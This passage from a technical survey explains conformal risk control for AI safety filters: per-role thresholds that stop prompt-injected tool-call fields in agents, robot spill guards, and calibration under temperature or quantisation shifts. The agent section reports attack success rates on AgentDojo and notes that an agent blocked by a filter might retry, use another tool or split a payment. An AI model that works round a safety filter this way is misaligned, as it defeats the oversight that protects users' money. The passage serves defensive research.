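Rahman and colleagues give each role its own budget and threshold. Their score compares a field's value with the untrusted text and with the user's request. It is higher when the value looks more like the untrusted text, so a high score is unsafe, and the filter allows fields that score at most τ. For a role with n calibration fields and a budget of α, it uses the highest τ for which

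(number of violated calibration fields allowed at τ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

This is conformal risk control, applied to one role at a time. If the role's calibration and deployment fields are exchangeable, the probability that a new field is violated and the filter allows it is at most α. When the filter blocks a field, the system restores a trusted value if it has one. Otherwise it rejects the call or passes it to a person.

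The calibration sets contained between 145 and 531 target fields, depending on the model. With a 1% budget, the threshold can allow four violated fields in a calibration set of 531 but none in a set of 145, because one violation there would give a bound of 2/146, or 1.4%.

Credentials are much rarer, with at most 22 calibration fields for any model, too few to support a budget below 4.3% (1/23). The method therefore pools credentials with targets and commands, and the 1% bound applies only to the pool as a whole. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, the bound would still allow up to 20% of them to be violated. The filter let no violated credentials through in the tests, but all six models together produced only about 91 credential fields. By Rahman and colleagues' estimate, that supports a limit of about 3%, and a 1% limit would need about 300 fields.

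The number of fields can also be misleading, because one task may produce several fields with the same role, and these tend to resemble each other, like several replies to one pharmacy question. The paper's main results are based on counting every field and assuming that the fields are independent. For agents that often fill several such fields in one task, Rahman and colleagues recommend counting each task as one case.

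### What the role budgets cost

The main experiments used recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office and travel tasks under attack. For comparison, the researchers built simplified imitations of two security systems, PACT and CaMeL, which track where values come from and apply fixed rules. The table gives averages over the six models. An attack counts as successful if it changes any high-risk field.

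| Filter | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if the system rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal budget for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Imitation of PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Imitation of CaMeL | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
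| Conformal budget for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The role budgets stopped every attack but resulted in the fewest completed tasks. The imitation of CaMeL, which blocks whole calls, completed more tasks and let 1% of attacks succeed. The single-budget filter was at a disadvantage on attacks because its budget was 10%, compared with 1% or 2% for the targets.

In another test, several single-threshold methods had the same 1% target budget as the role-based filter. Each either exceeded the budget, with violation rates up to 21.2%, or cut task completion on one model to 0.4%. The role-based filter kept target violations between 0.0% and 0.3%, with 9% to 15% of tasks completed. All methods in this test used a score with access to the attacker's text, which no deployed filter would have.

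Rahman and colleagues then froze the thresholds and applied them to eight new combinations of attack and model, with a 2% target budget. The role-based filter let through no violated targets. They also calibrated the filter on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested it on the fourth. It stayed within the budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, with a worst rate of 1.5%. The single conformal budget stayed within 2% in 12 of the 24.

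The paper calls these results measured compliance, because eight successful transfers do not bound the violation rate in a ninth. It claims a certificate only when the data are exchangeable or after recalibration on labelled data from the new conditions. A fixed threshold for each role, without the conformal correction, did just as well on the eight transfers, so the robustness there came from separating the roles. After recalibration, however, the correction raised the share of conditions within budget from 89.4% to 97.5%.

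One attack shows how a frozen threshold can fail. The score relies heavily on finding the attacker's text copied into a field. When the researchers removed that clue, a version of the score ranked violated targets above harmless ones only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. The frozen imitation of PACT then allowed violations in an average of 4.8% of all target fields, and in 60% in the worst case. Recalibrated role thresholds kept this rate below 0.1%, but with this score they blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. Only the role-based filter had new labels, so the comparison mainly shows the value of recalibrating.

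The guarantee covers only field values, so an agent can still choose the wrong tool, leave out a step or make its calls in the wrong order.

### Calibrating on unsafe cases alone

Even with a separate budget for target fields, the protection depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmark, attackers attacked 85% to 94% of target fields. If they attacked only 1% of a bank's target fields, every attack could succeed without exceeding a 1% budget. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this problem because it bounds the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are.

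Robotics researchers use the same idea, called class-wise calibration, for warning systems. They want to limit the miss rate, the share of unsafe situations that raise no alarm. They collect n unsafe cases and use the detector to score how safe each one looks, so a high score means a danger that is easy to miss. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, with k as before, and the system raises an alarm for anything that scores at or below it. A new unsafe case is exchangeable with the n calibration cases, so by the rank argument, which doesn't involve safe cases, it goes unflagged with probability at most α.

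*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied conformal prediction to driver warnings and robotic grasping, and needed only about 1/α unsafe cases, where α is the allowed miss rate. Safe cases are still useful for building a better detector. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a quadcopter's warning system used 25 unsafe flights, and adding safe flights reduced false alarms while preserving the guarantee on the miss rate.

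A bound on the miss rate does not determine how many of the released motions are unsafe. Suppose a guard misses 10% of unsafe motions and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposed motions.

| | 20% of proposals unsafe | 60% of proposals unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 200 | 600 |
| Unsafe proposals released | 20 | 60 |
| Safe proposals released | 760 | 380 |
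| Unsafe share of released motions | 2.6% | 13.6% |

The miss rate is 10% in both columns, but the released motions are about five times as likely to be unsafe in the second. The relevant figure for someone standing next to the robot is the last row, which depends on how often the generator produces unsafe motions.

The bound on the miss rate still holds if unsafe motions become more or less common, but not if the kinds of unsafe motion change. For example, if every spill in the calibration data came from a steep tilt, the guard may miss a spill from a wide-necked bottle tilted only slightly. The miss rate can then rise by up to the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe cases.

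### A guard that predicts spills

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated such a guard for a robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The arm tilts an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, and must not spill more than five grains. Its motions are proposed 16 steps at a time by a diffusion policy, which generates them by gradually removing noise from random motions. The researchers deliberately trained this policy to pour.

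The guard uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the outcome of a robot's motion, to simulate each motion the policy proposes. It estimates the probability of a spill at each predicted moment and takes the highest value. If that value is below a threshold ε, the robot carries out the first eight steps of the motion and the policy proposes a new one. Otherwise, a fallback controller holds the arm still.

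One version of the guard had only a camera, which shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full. The other also had a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no intervention, the camera-only version gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the motions that caused a spill, while the version with touch did so for one such motion.

For calibration, the researchers used 50 runs that ended in a spill and set a target miss rate of 12%. The score was 1 minus the highest predicted probability for the motion that caused the spill. Since k = ⌈51 × 0.88⌉ = 45, the threshold ε is the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. Barring ties, the guard would miss the five calibration spills with probabilities below ε, and it misses a new spill with probability at most 6/51, or 11.8%. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only guard and 0.24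 for the guard with touch.

| Guard | Full bottle: runs with a spill | Empty bottle: runs in which the robot could pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both guards missed 14% of spills, which is consistent with the bound. With 50 calibration runs, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points across calibration sets, and 50 test runs add more noise. The guard using the camera-only world model stopped 82% of the harmless pours with an empty bottle because it could not tell them from dangerous ones, while the guard using the world model with touch stopped 40%.

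False alarms also accumulate when every proposal is checked. If each check has an independent 5% chance of stopping a safe motion, ten checks stop about 40% of safe runs.

### After the fallback takes over

Each of these trials ended as soon as the guard overrode the policy. Until then, a guarded run is the same as an unguarded one because the guard has not yet changed any motions, so the calibration runs represent it well. Once the fallback acts, the robot can reach states that no calibration run contains, and the bound does not cover motions from those states. For example, the robot may be holding the bottle half tilted, with the rice already near the opening, when the policy proposes its next motion.

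A policy that can try again after a rejection has more chances to get an unsafe action past the guard. If it makes five unsafe proposals in a row and the guard independently misses each with probability 10%, at least one gets through 41% of the time. Agents can retry too. If a filter blocks a payment, the agent might use another tool or split the sum, and recorded runs cannot show how it would respond. One remedy is to certify complete runs of the frozen system, as Tabbara and colleagues did.

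Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Pixels to Proofs*, where a planner searches for safe motions inside a world model. They calibrate a safety checker using only images of violations, and put a separate conformal bound on the world model's prediction errors. They state that this bound assumes the errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. To make this assumption more plausible, they collect calibration data from runs with varied starting points and goals, and keep plans within a region that contains most of the calibration states. But a planner that searches for motions the checker accepts may find those it accepts wrongly.

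The fallback also has to work. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had the robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a learned fallback meant to prevent overheating. The fallback trained with a camera-only world model left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. The researchers then trained a model to predict infrared images from the camera's input, and the fallback trained with that model lifted the pan every time.

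In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user specify a forbidden outcome with a picture, and they calibrate a measure of how similar the current state is to that picture. A fallback steers the robot away when a different learned function predicts that it will come too close to the forbidden outcome. The calibration does not cover errors in this prediction or in the steering, and the paper assumes that the prediction errors are small. In a simulated driving task, the researchers calibrated the measure to recognise at least 99.5% of forbidden states. They started the car in 250 states from which it could have stayed safe, and the fallback kept it out of the forbidden region in 92.4% of them.

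### Why no useful bound covers every input

Separate bounds for roles and for unsafe cases are more informative than one average, but each still averages over many cases. A user would prefer a bound for the exact case at hand. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for no patient under 25. They examine how far a method can rule out such failures without assumptions about the data.

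Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had already examined the strictest version, in which a method predicts a range for a number and guarantees 95% coverage at every input, for every possible distribution. They proved that such ranges must have infinite expected length at almost every input, except at inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly.

Suppose, for example, that the pharmacy's filter had to keep the probability of releasing a wrong dose at or below 5% for every question. If a question isn't in the calibration set, the data fit equally well with a generator that always answers it correctly and one that always gets it wrong. If the generator is always wrong, the filter may release the reply at most 5% of the time. Because the data don't distinguish the two cases, the filter has to be just as strict when the generator is always right. Correct replies to similar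 questions don't help, because without further assumptions the error rate can jump from one question to the next. The filter therefore has to withhold at least 95% of replies to almost all new questions. The exception is a question that customers often ask in exactly the same words, which can have its own calibration set.

One compromise is to require at most 5% errors only in groups that make up at least 10% of cases. A method can achieve this by keeping the overall error rate at or below 0.5%, since even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs are continuous, essentially no method that meets this requirement can produce shorter ranges on average. The overall error budget shrinks in proportion to the size of the smallest protected group, just as Rahman and colleagues' aggregate budget shrinks in proportion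 to the share of the rare role.

### Groups chosen in advance

Useful guarantees are possible again if the user names a limited number of groups before calibration. The simplest method splits the calibration set by group and sets a separate threshold for each. The bound then requires exchangeability only within each group. The bound still averages over each group's members, so a filter that meets its target for questions about children can fail on most questions about newborns.

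The main drawback is that every group needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 cases at a 5% risk level. If a group makes up 1% of the pharmacy chain's questions, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten from it, so the filter has to withhold every reply in that group. The chain can collect extra questions from the group, as long as they are representative of it.

Smaller calibration sets also make the thresholds less reliable. With ten groups of 100 cases instead of one group of 1,000, the standard deviation of the true violation rate rises from about 0.7 to about 2.1 percentage points, so some groups will probably be well above the target. To certify with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% in every group, a regulator could divide the 5% chance of error equally among the ten groups. Each group would then need 528 trials without a violation, or 5,280 in total,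 compared with 299 for a single system.

If groups overlap, the filter can apply the strictest threshold among the groups a case belongs to, as Barber and colleagues' method does. Cherian and colleagues' adaptive claim filter instead fits one threshold function to all the groups. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes other compromises, including a method by Zhang and Candès that approximates coverage for individual inputs by assuming the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

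The family of groups must not be too rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. They prove that a guarantee for all exchangeable data is no better than the blanket 0.5% rule if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of questions in the data set. Suppose the pharmacy represents each question by 4,096 numbers. A ball is the set of all questions within some distance of a given one, and the pharmacy wants a guarantee for every ball that contains at least 10% of questions. The VC dimension of this family is 4,097, so the result applies to any data set of up to 2,047 questions. With two features, such as the customer's age and weight, the VC dimension is only 3.

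The filter also has to assign cases to the right groups. When Rahman and colleagues introduced errors into 10% of the role labels, the violation rate for target fields rose to 1.9%, and with errors in 30% it rose to 4.5%.

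## Changing the temperature or numerical precision after calibration

The bounds so far assume that an operator runs the model the same way during calibration and deployment. But operators often change a model's settings without retraining it, for example by lowering the sampling temperature to make its answers less random, or by storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantisation). Both changes alter the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, and therefore any conformal scores based on those probabilities.

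*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests how much such changes matter on multiple-choice and classification tasks, where the model scores every listed answer and returns a prediction set of the plausible ones. Coverage is the share of questions whose set contains the right answer. Weighting the calibration questions by likelihood ratios does nothing here because the inputs are the same, so every ratio is 1.

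### How temperature moves the scores

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. To turn the logits into probabilities, it divides them by the temperature T, takes the exponential of each result, and rescales the exponentials to add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between the divided logits, which concentrates the probability on the token with the highest logit.

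Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The score of an answer is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to it, so less likely answers score higher. The prediction set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

| Logit | Probability at T = 2 | Score at T = 2 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Score at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
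| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the set contains the first two answers at temperature 2 but only the first at temperature 0.5. If the second answer is right, lowering the temperature causes an error, even though the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

For a fixed threshold, coverage is the share of deployment questions whose right answer scores at or below the threshold. This is the cumulative distribution of the deployment scores, evaluated at the threshold. Correia and Louizos point out that only a change in the scores can therefore affect coverage.

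Suppose every question has these three logits. Among 100 calibration questions, the right answer ranks first in 75, second in 16 and third in 9, and new questions follow the same pattern. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. At temperature 2 this is 0.69, and the sets contain the right answer for 91% of questions. If the operator then lowers the temperature to 0.5, only the top-ranked answer still scores below 0.69, so coverage falls to 75%. Raising the temperature after calibration enlarges the sets. The threshold calibrated at 0.5 is 0.88, and at temperature 2 all three answers score below it, so every set contains all three.

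On an easier task, raising the temperature is the dangerous change. If the right answer ranks first in 95 of the 100 questions, calibrating at temperature 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.13. At temperature 2, even the top answer scores 0.49, which is above the threshold, so every set is empty and coverage is 0%.

Tuning the temperature on separate data before calibration is safe, but the temperature still affects how useful the prediction sets are. Dabah and Tirer (2024) studied temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's temperature so that its confidence matches its accuracy, in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. They found that it improved coverage within individual classes but made the sets larger when used with conformal methods that adapt to the input.

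### Twelve settings on four benchmarks

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They ran each model at twelve settings, combining four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) with three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits). The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (difficult questions with up to ten options), CommonsenseQA (questions with five options), DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) and MobileActions (data on function calls for phones).

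In the main test, the models ran at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. The researchers calibrated the threshold at each of the twelve settings. The table gives the average coverage over the eight models. The last column uses the worst calibration setting for each model.

| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
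|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The 63.9% for MMLU-Pro is specific to this grid and does not represent a typical mismatch. Since 0.5 was the lowest temperature tested, nine of the eleven other settings had a higher temperature, and the example above shows why moving to a higher temperature is harmful on hard tasks.

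Someone who tracked only set size could have mistaken the failure for an improvement, because smaller sets look more informative. The MMLU-Pro sets contained an average of 7.1 of about 9.5 available options with matched calibration, but only 2.6 with the worst mismatch. About half of the sets in the mismatched case left out the right answer.

Doula and Mühlhäuser found the same problem with a score that adds up the probabilities of the options from the top of the model's ranking downwards. On CommonsenseQA, its coverage was 98.3% with matched calibration, but with mismatched calibration it averaged 88.8% and fell to 82.2% in the worst case. This score is more conservative, which offset much of the effect of the shift, but not all of it.

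### Separating temperature from precision

Doula and Mühlhäuser ran two further comparisons. In one, they fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three precisions. In the other, they fixed the deployment precision at 4 bits and averaged over the four temperatures. They conclude that changing temperature or precision alone is enough to cause a mismatch. But the calibration settings still varied in both, so these averages do not fully isolate either effect.

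On MMLU-Pro, temperature mattered much more than precision. Averaging over the three precisions barely changed the mismatched coverage, from 63.9% to 64.8%. Averaging over the four temperatures raised it to 84.2%, which implies an average of about 91% at the three higher temperatures. In that average, calibrations that produced too much coverage offset those that produced too little, and the worst calibration setting gave only about 79%.

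On DBPedia-14, precision affected mismatched coverage for some models, but using fewer bits did not reliably lower it. At temperature 0.5, Qwen2.5-3B had mismatched coverage of 79.5% at 4 bits, and the published averages imply about 89% at the two higher precisions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 87.1% at 4 bits and about 81% at the higher precisions.

Qwen2.5-3B's threshold for 4 bits and temperature 0.5 was apparently the largest of the twelve. The figures imply that this threshold gives about 94% coverage when only the precision changes, to 8 or 16 bits.

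### Where coverage rose

Mismatched calibration sometimes raised coverage above the target. On MobileActions, whether coverage was above or below the target depended on the target level. The table again shows models running at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, with thresholds from the other eleven settings.

| Coverage target | Average mismatched coverage | Models above the target on average |
|---|---|---|
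| 95% | 92.2% | 1 of 8 |
| 90% | 89.7% | 4 of 8 |
| 80% | 85.4% | 8 of 8 |
| 70% | 81.3% | 8 of 8 |

Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts whether coverage will rise or fall, but the three-answer example suggests one. Lowering the temperature reduces the score of a right answer that ranks first and usually raises the score of one that ranks lower. If the target is well below the model's accuracy, the threshold falls among the scores for questions the model gets right, so a lower temperature raises coverage. If the target is above the model's accuracy, the threshold falls among the scores for questions it gets wrong, and coverage drops. For answers of several tokens, this is only a rough guide, because the audit applied the temperature to each token separately, which can change the answers' ranking.

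A change of settings that raises coverage in one direction can sharply lower it in the other. When Qwen2.5-7B ran on DBPedia-14 at temperature 0.5 and 4 bits, thresholds from other settings gave 94.6% coverage on average. But worst-case coverage averaged only 22.0% across the four deployment temperatures. The worst case at temperature 0.5 was 88.1%, which accounts for that entire average (88.1%/4 = 22.0%). The worst threshold at each of the other three temperatures must therefore have produced almost only empty sets, as in the easy task above.

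### The largest threshold on a list

If the operator knows which setting the model uses, the best remedy is to keep a separate threshold for each setting. When the model chooses from listed answers, this needs no new human labels, because the operator can rerun the same labelled questions at each setting. The problem is harder when the filter receives only the probabilities, for example from a model hosted by another company.

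A threshold calibrated on cases pooled from all settings gives a valid bound if deployment uses the settings in the same proportions as the pool, but the bound can fail at an individual setting. In the main MMLU-Pro test, pooled calibration gave 68.6% coverage.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's simpler remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each setting on a list and always use the largest. Raising a threshold only adds answers to a set, so each new set contains the one that the setting's own threshold would have produced. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α at every setting on the list and for any mixture of them. The guarantee would not apply at a temperature of 0.3, which is not on the list.

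*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) studies the general problem, in which a new case may come from any of several known sources, such as different hospitals. The basic method builds a conformal set for each source and returns every answer that appears in at least one of them. If all sources use the same score, this is equivalent to using the largest threshold. The combined set can be much larger than any single one if the sources favour different answers.

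To make the prediction set smaller, Yang and Jin work out what the smallest set covering every source would be if the sources' distributions were known. For each input, this set keeps an answer if a weighted sum of its probabilities under the different sources exceeds 1. Sources that are harder to cover get more weight. Their method estimates this sum from training data, uses the estimate as the score, and then calibrates separately on each source. Poor estimates make the sets larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. In experiments that included satellite images and data on medical services, the learned score gave much smaller sets than combining ordinary conformal sets did.

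### Inferring the setting from the probabilities

The second remedy in the audit is meant to avoid using the largest threshold for every question. It divides a 10% error budget between two stages. The first stage uses half of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each setting at a 5% error rate.

The second stage estimates which setting the model is using. For a new question, it computes the prediction set's size under each of the twelve thresholds. A small classifier, trained on part of the remaining data, estimates the setting from these sizes. Conformal calibration on the rest of the data turns this estimate into a list of plausible settings that includes the true one with probability at least 95%. The method then applies the largest threshold among the listed settings.

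An error can occur only if the list omits the true setting or the correct threshold fails. Each happens at most 5% of the time, so the total error rate is at most 10%. But this bound is an average over settings, and it requires that deployment use them in the same proportions as the second-stage data. If all twelve settings are equally common, the 5% of omissions could all involve one setting, which would then be missing from the list 60% of the times it was used. Taking the largest of all twelve thresholds avoids this problem because its error bound holds for each setting separately.

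The table compares the average number of answers in a set when the models run at 4 bits, averaged over the eight models and four temperatures.

| Benchmark | Threshold for the true setting | Largest of the 12 thresholds | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The two-stage method produced larger sets on the first two benchmarks because its first stage must meet a stricter 5% limit. It produced smaller sets on the other two, where narrowing the list of settings reduced set size more than the stricter limit increased it. On MMLU-Pro, both methods returned nearly every option, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user almost no information. Recording the temperature and precision would avoid this problem.

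### Giving older cases less weight

Just after changing a setting, an operator may have many labelled cases from before the change but few from after it. To handle data that are not exchangeable, Barber and colleagues give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight.

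Their bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (Σ wᵢdᵢ)/(1 + Σ wᵢ).

As in their unweighted bound, dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the score sequence before and after case i and the new case trade places. Each calibration case's distance counts in proportion to its weight, so a case that differs greatly from the new one has little effect on the bound if its weight is small. If the cases are independent and the score distributions of case i and the new case are a distance t apart, dᵢ is at most 2t − t².

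Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 labelled replies and collected the last 200 after lowering the model's temperature. The score distributions before and after the change are 0.3 apart, so dᵢ is at most 0.51 for the older replies and 0 for the recent ones. The recent replies get a weight of 1. The last column uses a standard measure of how many equally weighted cases the weighted sample is equivalent to.

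| Weight of each older reply | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 points | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 15 points | 378 |
| 0.01 | 2 points | 217 |
| 0 | 0 points | 201 |

Here the pharmacy should discard the older replies, since 200 recent ones are enough for a 5% risk level. With only ten recent replies, it could not set a usable threshold from them alone, but adding the 800 older ones at a weight of 0.1 would allow a loss of up to 45 points. Weighting therefore helps little after a large, sudden change.

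Weights are more useful when the scores drift gradually. The operator can then multiply a case's weight by a constant factor ρ < 1 for each step back in time. If the distribution moves by at most ε per case, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this limit is 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for 1,000 equally weighted cases. After a sudden change, the loss is at most ρᵏ once k new cases have arrived, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 after 300.

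Such weights also limit how small the risk level can be. With ρ = 0.99 and a long history, the calibration weights add up to about 99, so the new case has 1% of the total weight. No finite threshold exists for a risk level below 1%, however many older cases the operator has.

Barber and colleagues tested this weighting with ρ = 0.99 and a 90% target. On the Australian electricity data, it raised average coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and widened the prediction intervals by about 7%. In simulations with two sudden changes, it raised coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%. When the data were independent draws from one distribution, coverage stayed close to 90%, as expected from the theory.

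The operator must choose the weights without looking at the calibration data. A rough idea of how the data are changing can be enough, whereas likelihood-ratio weights require a good estimate of the ratio for each case. The operator also cannot tell from the bound whether a shift will raise or lower coverage. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case resembles none of the calibration cases. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weighted approach from coverage to expected loss.

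### Open-ended text

The audit covers only tasks with listed answers, so that the same answers can be scored at every setting. Its figures do not carry over to open-ended text, where changing the temperature changes the replies as well as their scores. If the pharmacy raises its generator's temperature, the model may write wrong doses that it would not have written before, and a separate rating model may score them as more or less plausible. The violation rate could rise or fall by more or less than the audit's figures suggest.

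Recalibration also requires more labelling for open-ended text, because a pharmacist's verdict on one reply can't be reliably applied to a different reply to the same question. To calibrate twelve settings with 1,000 replies each, the pharmacy could need up to 12,000 verdicts. A multiple-choice test could reuse the same 1,000 labelled questions for all twelve settings, since the right answers don't change with temperature.

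## Deploying a new model on calibration data from an old one

An operator sometimes needs a bound on a new model before running it. A laboratory that synthesises the molecules a model proposes may learn that one is unsafe only by making it, and an agent's bad payment has gone through by the time anyone can label it. In such cases, the only labelled outputs come from an older model with an acceptable record. The pharmacy chain is in an easier position because its pharmacists could mark the new model's replies before any customer sees them, but reusing old verdicts would save them that work.

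Reusing the old model's calibration data without adjustment can break the guarantee, as Chen and colleagues found when they applied thresholds calibrated on GPT-4's answers to answers from other models. But the operator knows more about this shift than about most others. If it runs both models, it can compute how likely each is to write a given reply. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to limit how far a new model may depart from an old one.

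### Reweighting the old cases

Suppose the chain has fine-tuned its text generator, while the customers' questions and the rating model stay the same. For any question, the new model's expected loss is the sum, over all possible replies, of the probability that the new model writes the reply times the reply's loss. Multiplying and dividing each term by the old model's probability changes nothing:

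Σ new(reply) · loss = Σ old(reply) · [new(reply)/old(reply)] · loss

The right-hand side is an average over the old model's replies, with each loss multiplied by the likelihood ratio w = new(reply)/old(reply). If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write a certain wrong reply, that reply's loss counts three times. The identity holds only if the old model could have written every reply the new one might write.

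This gives an estimate of the new violation rate. Weighting the calibration quantile gives a conformal bound under covariate shift, as Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019. Here the input is the question and the reply, and the outcome is the pharmacist's verdict, which doesn't depend on which model wrote the reply.

Take the n calibration cases and the new case, and mix them up so that nobody can tell which is new. If case i is the new one, the probability of the data is new(i) times the old probabilities of all the others. That equals wᵢ times the old probabilities of all n + 1 cases, a product that is the same for every i. The chance that case i is the new one is therefore

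wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ₊₁).

With equal ratios, each share is 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary rank argument. The threshold is the score at which the running total of these shares reaches 1 − α, as with Barber and colleagues' weights. A new score exceeds this threshold with probability at most α.

### An example with five replies

Suppose the chain has five labelled replies from the old model and accepts a risk level of 40%, since five replies are too few to support a strict one. As before, a correct reply scores 0, a wrong reply's score is its rating, and a high score is unsafe. The new reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.

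| Old reply | Score | Likelihood ratio | Share of total weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 42% | 83% |

The new reply has the remaining 17%. Without weights, the threshold would be the fourth-smallest score, 0.7. With weights, the first four replies have only 42% of the total weight, less than the required 60%, so the threshold rises to 0.9. The new model is more likely to write replies like the fifth, which is wrong but highly rated.

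The threshold also depends on the new reply's own ratio. If that ratio were 5, the five old replies together would have only half of the weight, so no finite threshold would qualify and the filter would have to withhold the reply. The same happens at any ratio above 3.3.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 5²/8, or about 3.1, so the five replies are about as informative as three equally weighted ones. The loss can be much larger. If one reply out of 1,000 has a ratio of 145 and the others share the rest of the weight equally, the effective sample size is about 46.

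A large effective sample size doesn't show that the old data cover the new model's behaviour. Suppose that 10% of the time the new model writes a kind of reply the old one never writes, and otherwise behaves like the old one. Every calibration reply then has a ratio of 0.9, and the effective sample size equals n. But the calibration set contains no information about the new kind of reply.

### A model chosen with the same data

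The derivation assumes that the new model does not depend on the calibration cases. Developers often train the new model on verdicts about the old one's outputs. If the new case had been among the old ones, training would have produced a different model, so the weights above are no longer correct. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues, working on biomolecular design, named this problem feedback covariate shift and extended weighted conformal prediction to a single round of it. In 2024, Prinster, Stanton, Liu and Saria extended the theory to many rounds and, in principle, to any data distribution. Their exact weights add up the probability of the data over every order in which the cases could have arrived. Twenty cases have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so practical versions use approximations.

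These methods give valid prediction sets for a given model, but that guarantee doesn't cover comparing several models and deploying the most aggressive one that looks safe. Choosing this way favours models whose risk the data happen to understate, as in the pharmacy example, where the filter's rating model was chosen from 20 using one calibration set. Prinster and colleagues therefore include the choice of model in the calibration.

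### Capping the likelihood ratio

Conformal policy control starts with an old model that is already safe enough and a new model optimised in any way the developer likes. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions.) It blends the two by capping the likelihood ratio at a number β. The blended model writes a reply with probability proportional to

min(new(reply), β · old(reply)).

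The blend is the old model when β is small enough that the cap applies to every reply, and the new model when β is large enough that the cap never applies.

Suppose the pharmacy's old model refers a customer to the pharmacist 60% of the time, gives a dose from memory 30% of the time and quotes the leaflet 10% of the time. The new model also gives a dose from memory 30% of the time, but it refers the customer 10% of the time and quotes the leaflet 60% of the time. Doses from memory are wrong one time in ten, and the other replies are never wrong. The table shows the blend at five caps.

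| β | Refers to pharmacist | Dose from memory | Quotes leaflet | Violation rate | New-model drafts accepted | Old-model drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (old model) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3% | 17% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
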